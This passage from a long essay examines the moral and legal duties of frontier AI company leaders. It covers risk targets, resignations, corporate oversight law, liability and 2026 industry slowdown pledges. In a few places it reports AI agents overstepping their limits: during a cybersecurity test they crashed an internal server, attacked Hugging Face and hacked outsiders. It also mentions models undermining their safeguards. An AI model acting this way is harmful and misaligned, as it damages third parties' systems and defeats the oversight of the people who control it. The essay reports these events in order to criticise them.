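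| Use | A limit that the manufacturer must show it meets | A goal for judging plants and rules | A forecast |

The aviation figure comes from a simple argument. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which leaves one in a billion for each:

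$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a single type of failure in a single hour, while the 10 percent figure covers everything that might go wrong with a technology over an unstated period. It would therefore be meaningless to divide one by the other and call AI 100 million times too dangerous.

A fairer comparison asks how likely an exposed person is to die in a given year. The leaders' estimates can't be converted, because they don't come with a period, but Hubinger's can. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, spread evenly, is a yearly risk of

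$$1-(1-0.10)^{1/10} \approx 1.05\ \text{percent}.$$

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death, or about one in two million per year. Hubinger's figure is about 21,000 times higher. If Hubinger were overestimating the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be about 21 times the goal.

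This comparison can show that the stated risks are far above what people accept from other dangerous industries, even allowing for enormous errors in the estimates, but not that the estimates are right. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, compares a whole industry with a single power station, and doesn't show how much risk any one company adds. Still, the scale of the harm doesn't justify a looser limit, since aviation rules require lower probabilities for worse consequences.

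Targets can also fail. Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit didn't apply to it. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. An alarming estimate is of little use unless somebody has decided beforehand what level of risk will stop the work.

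In an appendix to the Rogers report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At Anthropic, by contrast, Marks says that concern increases with seniority. A leader who shares his engineers' fears can't use the defense available to NASA's managers, who wrongly believed the risk was small.

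### Whether the codes apply to AI companies

Nobody needs a licence to build a frontier model, so no professional board can stop a reckless AI executive from practising. That limits enforcement, but most states also exempt engineers employed by manufacturers from licensing, and hardly anyone thinks this freed engineers at Thiokol or Boeing from their duty to the public. AI researchers also have their own code, which AAAI, a leading association for AI research, adapted from ACM's. NSPE would hold anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to the standards of a licensed engineer. It has also asked for a named person with authority to approve or reject an AI project, and for outside verification under a professional engineer. NSPE's members would gain work from these proposals, and few of them know how to evaluate a frontier model. Giving a named person a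 veto is still a good idea, because it would prevent a company from spreading a decision across so many people that nobody is responsible for it.

Executives have this duty even if they aren't engineers. If putting on the management hat removed it, the person making the decision would no longer have it. The ACM code defines a leader as anyone with influence or managerial responsibility and gives leaders "a heightened responsibility". The NSPE code covers only engineers, but its closing note states that "real persons" set company policies, and its rules forbid engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts.

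An executive without technical training may not understand what he is approving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the decision-maker write a statement showing that he can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. He would also list what he doesn't understand and whether that matters. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they haven't yet tested it with real decision-makers. Even so, a chief executive who couldn't write such a statement would have good reason to withhold his approval.

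The objection that no accepted method can estimate the risk is harder to answer. Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge, but nobody can do the same for the chance that superintelligence will escape control. Aviation has a smaller version of this problem. Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing alone would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years, and regulators don't accept failure probabilities for software at all. Instead, they require a strict development process, with stricter requirements when the possible consequences are worse. Without a number, engineers have to rely on other evidence, and if they can't produce enough, the plane doesn't fly. Barrett and colleagues note that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence, while frontier developers increasingly make decisions under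 time pressure.

Codes also grew out of hazards that people had already seen. Thiokol's engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, whereas no one has examined a superintelligence. It would be unfair to blame a leader for breaking a standard that nobody has written. But under the ACM code, when a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and suitable standards of care don't exist, professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". Companies have also already named some of the hazards. For example, OpenAI's safety framework covers models that undermine the safeguards placed on them.

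Leaders can answer that these frameworks are the new standards. Singhal, writing in November 2026, objects that the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The international guide on safety standards defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. A company that decides for itself what is tolerable has shown only that its model stays within limits it chose, which Singhal considers closer to security than to safety.

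The MAX shows how much can go wrong even when a company doesn't set its own safety targets. The FAA set the safety categories and targets but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. AI companies mostly write the targets as well. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but leaves most of the content to the developers. Singhal accepts that the safeguards are necessary and leaves open how well they work, so the criticism doesn't establish that any company's models are too dangerous. It does mean that a leader can't prove he met his professional duty by showing that he followed his own policy.

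### Resigning and staying to object

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI. He left the industry altogether. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and quit two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

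Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". Since he wasn't reporting a breach, the NSPE rule about withdrawing from substandard work didn't strictly require him to leave. But the codes allowed him to refuse to contribute to a project that he considered too dangerous. Under the ACM code, a professional's own ethical judgment should be the final guide to whether to accept an assignment.

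De George, who also criticized the excuse that "everybody's doing it", proposed a test in the early 1980s for when engineers may go public and when they must. They may if the danger is serious and they have told their superiors and tried the other channels inside the company. They must only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will work. The requirements to raise the danger internally matter less in Coxon's case, because Amodei had been describing it publicly for years. Coxon's post offered little evidence, but Hubinger's public agreement gave it some support.

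It is unclear how much the resignation achieved. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Murphy (2026), in *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*, notes that days later Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. But Amodei's stated reasons were the prospect of self-improving AI and the summer's cyberattacks, so the timing doesn't prove that Coxon persuaded him.

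Hubinger thought Coxon was right about the danger and stayed. Someone who leaves gives up pay and influence, which makes their warning more believable, but they can leave only once, and the company may replace them with someone less worried. Someone who stays keeps access to information and a chance to affect decisions, but the company gets their skill and the use of their good name, and they may slowly get used to compromises that would once have shocked them. McDonald stayed at Thiokol after testifying. The company demoted him, reinstated him after protests from Congress, and then put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. His case shows that staying can do a great deal of good, though he needed powerful protectors.

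Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger to stay. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he was directly helping to build what he feared, while Hubinger's job is to make models safer. Staying is easier to defend for someone whose work reduces the risk, whose objections sometimes change decisions and who knows in advance what would make them leave. Employees can also act together, as more than 1,300 at frontier companies did in July 2026 when they called for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that Coxon asked researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of continuing their work on the grounds that "it's happening anyway".

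Leaders have a duty to keep both options open. The IEEE code forbids retaliation against people who report violations. OpenAI fell short of the spirit of that rule until May 2024, when it dropped exit agreements that threatened the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision.

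## What corporate governance and liability law demand

A chief executive manages other people's money, so he could also defend himself by arguing that he owes it to the shareholders to race. Whether he has that duty is partly a question of business ethics and partly one of law.

### Three theories of what managers owe

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 magazine essay that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money as possible while conforming to society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". This view supports racing only if the added risk of catastrophe is tiny or the shareholders don't believe in it, because a catastrophe would kill them too. Someone with a twentieth of her savings in an AI company would be foolish to accept an extra 1 percent chance of dying in return for a higher profit there. Friedman also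 left harm to outsiders mostly to governments, but that offers little protection while laws on frontier AI are so new.

Under stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman developed in a 1984 book on management, managers should consider everyone who can affect the company or is affected by it. For a technology that could kill everyone, that means all of humanity, including patients waiting for cures. But the theory doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so a leader who wants to race can sincerely say that he reached that decision by balancing them all.

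Joseph Heath, the philosopher who would excuse a firm only if it had lobbied for better rules, argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that managers shouldn't profit from market failures, even where the law allows it. In his view, companies may seek profit because competition usually pushes them to make what people want at a low price. That justifies competing hard, even if it ruins a rival, but it doesn't justify profiting by pushing costs onto outsiders or hiding defects from customers.

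On this view, OpenAI can rightly take Anthropic's customers with a better model, but it would be wrong to skip tests to release the model sooner if that put strangers in more danger. Suppose that launching three months early earns a company an extra $20 billion and adds one in 100,000 to the risk of human extinction, or 80,000 expected deaths. Even at $1 million a life, a tenth of the value that Jones uses for Americans, outsiders bear a cost of $80 billion so that the company can gain $20 billion.

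Heath doesn't expect every company to hold back alone. If its rivals all pollute, a company may be unable to survive by staying clean, which would excuse its polluting but not make it permissible. Under his lobbying test, leaders who race might qualify for this excuse if they campaign for a binding speed limit, but not if they fight it. Even for those who campaign for the limit, the excuse would probably fail the test of proportion that the Krupp judges applied.

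### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers, and hardly any tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

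An AI company sued for negligence therefore can't escape liability by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Common practice still counts as evidence of what is reasonable, and Hand stressed that a radio receiver was cheap and available. His reasoning fits the monitoring tools that OpenAI already had and didn't use on its cybersecurity test. It fits less well with a reliable alignment method, which nobody has invented, though a court could still ask whether the company should have gone ahead without one.

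In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand put the test into a formula. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of the harm it prevents times the size of the loss:

$$B < P\,L.$$

Take a disaster that kills a million people, which at $10 million a life is a loss of $10 trillion. A delay that cuts its probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 billion, so a company that refuses to spend $5 billion on the delay is negligent. Competitive pressure enters through $B$, because a company that delays loses sales. But customers who switch to a rival still get a model, so from society's point of view most of that revenue isn't a loss at all. (If the rival's model is as dangerous, the delay also prevents less harm.)

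### Directors who don't watch

Company law mainly protects the company. When directors' poor oversight has cost the company money, shareholders can sue them on its behalf. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 decision about the health-care company Caremark. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for bringing serious problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore problems reported through it.

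For two decades, such suits almost never succeeded. Then, in 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

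Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders said that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Boeing agreed to reforms that included appointing a director with safety experience. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, another Delaware judge held that executives, like directors, have a duty of oversight.

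Safety is surely mission critical for a company that warns of human extinction. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows what a claim against directors for failed oversight might look like. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, compiled the timeline. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to the cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. It is not publicly known whether the directors responsible for safety heard any of this before the attack. If they didn't, the reporting system may have been inadequate. If they did, they would have to explain why they let the tests continue.

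Even so, shareholders would probably struggle to win. They would have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and carelessness isn't enough. Delaware judges have also applied the duty mostly to lawbreaking and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. A board that studied a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, recorded a careful discussion and voted to carry on might well be safe from this kind of suit. If the risk was unacceptable, the careful discussion makes the decision morally worse, because the directors can't say they didn't understand the risk.

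### Punishing the person in charge

American food and drug law makes it easier for prosecutors to convict executives. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicines, although nobody proved that he knew about the shipments. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Park's fine was $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose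 company had caused a salmonella outbreak.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine fits the idea that a chief executive is responsible for what he could have stopped. It would largely avoid the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed to the outcome. But it applies only where a statute already makes the underlying violation a crime, and courts have developed it mainly for public health laws.

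| Rule | What it protects | Who can bring a case | Why it fits extinction badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | People and property | Injured people or their families | There are no survivors to sue |
| Directors' duty of oversight | The company and its shareholders' investment | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | It requires bad faith, and there is no company left to repay |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Public health | Government prosecutors | It needs a criminal statute, and after extinction nobody is left to enforce one |

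Prosecutors can act before anyone is harmed if the law makes the dangerous conduct itself a crime. Shipping contaminated food, for example, is a crime even if nobody falls ill. A legislature could similarly make it an offense to train an AI model without certain safeguards.

Damages deter badly even when people survive. If a disaster of size $H$ has probability $p$ and the company has assets of $A$, the company expects to pay only

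$$p \times \min(H, A).$$

Before its public offering, Anthropic expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster costs the world $100 billion on average, but a company worth $1.5 trillion would expect to pay only $15 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. If it considered only damages, it would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, and it would expect to pay nothing for human extinction.

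The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested a way around this problem. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company ran, so that it would pay while it still could. The Hugging Face break-in might be such a case. However, judges would have to estimate risks that experts can't agree on, and the Supreme Court has generally limited punitive damages to less than ten times the actual loss.

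### Who can stop the chief executive

Since the courts would arrive too late, much depends on who can intervene beforehand.

| Company | Who can remove the leader | Who else can stop a project | Public benefit corporation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The board, whose members the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints | The nonprofit's safety committee, which can halt releases | Yes |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which an independent trust elects | The trust, indirectly, by replacing directors | Yes |
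| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which answers to founders with most of the votes | No |
| Meta | The board, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect it | In practice, nobody against Zuckerberg's wishes | No |
| xAI | SpaceX, which absorbed xAI and which Musk controls | In practice, nobody against Musk's wishes | No |

OpenAI has the strictest rule on paper. When it restructured in October 2025, it accepted binding terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Attorney General, who represents the public, can take disputes about these terms to court.

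The nonprofit is less independent than this suggests. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. But the committee does use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested two model delays and met no resistance.

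In September 2026 the nonprofit added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. It is unusual for a new director to publish such a statement, and OpenAI's directors now have a warning from a fellow director.

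Anthropic's structure gives outsiders influence over the board but also protects its founders' power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes a trust of financially disinterested people who elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

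Public shareholders have almost no say, which badly weakens the defense that investors force the leaders to race. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warns public shareholders that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Ordinary shareholders can't vote out Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg, and they don't choose OpenAI's directors. Hassabis is the only one of the leaders who has a boss. Shareholders can still sell, which makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares, but this puts much less pressure on the leaders than a vote would.

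### What public-benefit status adds

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in balancing the two. Members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2 percent of the company or, when it is listed, at least $2 million in shares. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders", which is why the company added the trust.

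Public benefit corporation status mainly permits directors to slow down, rather than requiring them to. Directors of an ordinary company also have broad freedom to do so, since courts rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith. Alphabet's board, for example, could reasonably justify slowing down on the grounds that a disaster would be terrible for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can go further and openly give up profit for the public's sake. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status by May 2024, well before it merged with SpaceX.

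Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have tested how much a charitable mission binds a company's leaders. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal, and Musk said he would appeal. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so neither Altman nor Musk can cite the case as proof on that question.

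### What a prospectus is for

Anthropic (2026) raised roughly $79 billion before fees in its initial public offering. Securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company that clearly warns them of catastrophe has done much of what that law requires. About 30 percent of Anthropic's filing, or 69,800 words, is about risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats the dangers only as possible harms to Anthropic. He proposes a separate public statement of the harm its products could do to everyone else.

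The filing also warns investors that the company's own statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A plaintiff can indeed use them to prove that the company knew of the danger, and knowingly taking an unreasonable risk can lead to punitive damages. This gives a leader's lawyers a perverse reason to prefer that he say less. But a leader who hides what he believes is morally at least as much to blame as one who publishes it, and he has also deprived other people of the warning.

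### What an executive might have to pay today

The main laws on frontier AI put their penalties on companies rather than on the people who run them:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The state's Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state's Attorney General |
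| EU AI Act, as it applies to general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty about every eight minutes. At that rate, a European fine of 3 percent of annual revenue could reach about $2 billion. An EU directive will make companies strictly liable for defective software that they put on the market after 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove carelessness. But like the fines, the directive is aimed at manufacturers and other businesses rather than their leaders.

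SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. The older, stronger framework, unlike the new one, includes a promise to stop development at critical levels of capability. A leader who keeps to the new framework may face no penalty for breaking the older, voluntary one, but he would still be breaking his word to people who relied on it.

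Limited liability protects a company's shareholders, but executives can still be sued for wrongs they commit themselves. In a case California's Supreme Court decided in 1986, a condominium resident had put up outside lights after a burglary. The board ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court allowed her to sue the individual directors for their own negligence. Someone injured by an AI system might similarly sue a chief executive who had personally ordered its release, but would have to show that the decision caused the injury. It would be harder to hold an executive liable for merely failing to ask about the system's risks.

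In a November 2026 passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI regulation should not replace or weaken existing tort liability, the law under which people can claim compensation for harm. He argues that companies should be liable, in proportion to their fault, for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI legislation. This is consistent with *The T.J. Hooper*, since a company could meet every official requirement and still be careless. Amodei also rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety.

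His standard depends on fault, though, so if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its model still kills people, the victims bear the loss. By contrast, courts often make people who blast with explosives pay for the damage however careful they were, which gives them a reason to blast less as well as more carefully. Under a negligence rule, judges mostly look at how a company built a model and seldom at whether it should have built one so soon. Strict liability would give companies in a race a financial reason to slow down. It might also delay useful products, and it wouldn't solve the problem of a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

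### Guilty without blame, and to blame without guilt

Park may have been only slightly to blame for the rats. The court convicted him largely because of his position, and a legislature can have good reason to allow that, since the threat of conviction makes executives check for problems. A similar AI law might punish a leader whose staff had deceived him. He would have failed in his role but done little that deserves resentment, so a small fine would be fairer than prison.

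More often, a leader may be to blame for something that no court will hold him legally responsible for. People whom an AI company merely endangers usually can't recover damages, however great the danger, because they can't show an injury. But many American states make it a crime to recklessly expose someone to a substantial risk of death, even if no one gets hurt. To convict an AI executive, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that his decisions created such a risk and that taking it was a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. The defense would call experts who think the risk is small, and would quote the Treasury secretary saying that the country can't pause. The executive would probably be acquitted, which would show only that the prosecution had failed to remove every reasonable doubt.

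## What a leader who cannot stop alone still owes

Four strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, and the only boat takes all four of them to launch. None of them can save her alone, but that doesn't excuse doing nothing, because each can call to the others and start pushing. A leader who can't end the AI race alone is in a similar position, except that he also helped create the danger.

Philosophers disagree about who has the duty in such a case. Stephanie Collins argued in a 2013 paper that the strangers can't have it as a group, because they don't yet have a way to make decisions together. Instead, she argued, each has an individual duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) that the strangers can hold the duty jointly even before they organise, if they can see what they could achieve together. On her view,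 each should then ask what "we" ought to do, and do his part.

In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Elizabeth Cripps discusses a problem where, as in the AI race, the people who need to cooperate are also causing the harm. She distinguishes promoting collective action from cutting one's own emissions to what a fair scheme would allow, and she gives priority to promoting collective action. By that reasoning, a leader like Altman or Amodei need not begin by slowing down alone, but must seriously try to bring about a general slowdown.

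A leader can clearly breach a duty to promote cooperation, though critics object that such duties are too vague to break. Since Kant, philosophers have distinguished duties that require a definite act, such as keeping a promise, from duties like charity, which leave people some choice about when and how much to give. A duty to promote cooperation is more like charity. Nobody can say how many times a leader must telephone his rivals, so one who has given a single speech about cooperation can say he has done his share. But a leader who never tries to promote cooperation has breached the duty, and one who obstructs it has done something worse.

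For the head of an AI company, the duty can be turned into acts that outsiders can check:

- He publicly promises to slow down if named rivals do.
- He lets outsiders verify what his company is doing.
- He publishes what the company knows about the dangers.
- He supports binding rules for the whole industry.
- He doesn't lobby against such rules or pay others to do it.

An offer to slow down if rivals do too is an especially good test of a leader's sincerity, because he loses little if they refuse. A leader who says he would slow down if the others did, but never makes the offer, gives people a reason to doubt him.

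### What the companies promised in 2026

In a June essay on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did so too. This came close to a conditional promise, but the institute only predicted what Anthropic would do and named no rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats the statement as a striking offer from a market leader. In November, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He may have meant a complete halt, or one that China ignored, but a rival who read both passages couldn't tell whether the June offer still stood.

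In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures at an early count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signers promised nothing, and Fortune (2026) found their language careful and slightly vague. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The complaint is fair against Amodei, who can halt a training run, but not against the engineers, who can't.

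The statement still did some good. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That knowledge is part of what companies lack in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

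On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. ABC News reports that he considered a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible global agreement. He thought shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

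He also said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. If so, a leader who gains time by slowing down must also use it for safety work.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk responded that "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk made no commitment in his reply, and Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. A Google researcher who signed the July statement listed Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow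 down. Google made its clearest commitment at the end of the month, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went to the White House.

There, on 29 September, Pichai, Amodei, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

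1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord, which Amodei called only "a start", creates no legal requirements and sets no limit on speed. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Controls also do little good if executives ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before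 the company's models began hacking outsiders.

Trump called the companies' voluntary pledge "morally binding", and he had a point. People owe it to others to keep their voluntary promises, even if no court will enforce them. Each company that signed now owes the public an outside auditor, and its leader can't later excuse not having one by saying that no law required it.

### Amodei's five principles and what Anthropic has done about them

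On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describe these principles and Anthropic's voluntary steps.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
| --- | --- | --- |
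| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | It publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or testers it licenses, with government power to block releases and internal training | Outsiders review its work, but can't block it |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access | It has admitted a team from the evaluator METR |
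| Speed limit on self-improvement | For example, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors | It waits 14 days after training each model |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or release beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety | It has delayed its next model |

None of this binds anyone yet, and a 14-day wait is short. If a company produces a new model every 90 days and the wait adds its full length to each cycle, the cycle grows to 104 days. Progress then slows by about 13 percent, or by less if the staff can do other useful research during the wait.

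The delay is more substantial. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance capabilities to work such as alignment. A company that only wanted good publicity could have done less. But large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was voluntary. Amodei also announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late for the news to reduce what the company raised from investors.

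*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) noted that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails that day. Altman had already briefed his staff on three proposals the industry was discussing, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The Information expected OpenAI to find pacing difficult and agreement among all the developers even harder.

### What the evaluators can see

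The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest to check, because the evaluators can say publicly whether a company has kept it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work there. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

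Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Critics of Anthropic were soon quoting it as evidence of how fast the company was accelerating, so the access was more than public relations. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable justification, since a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to build AI would help its rivals. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

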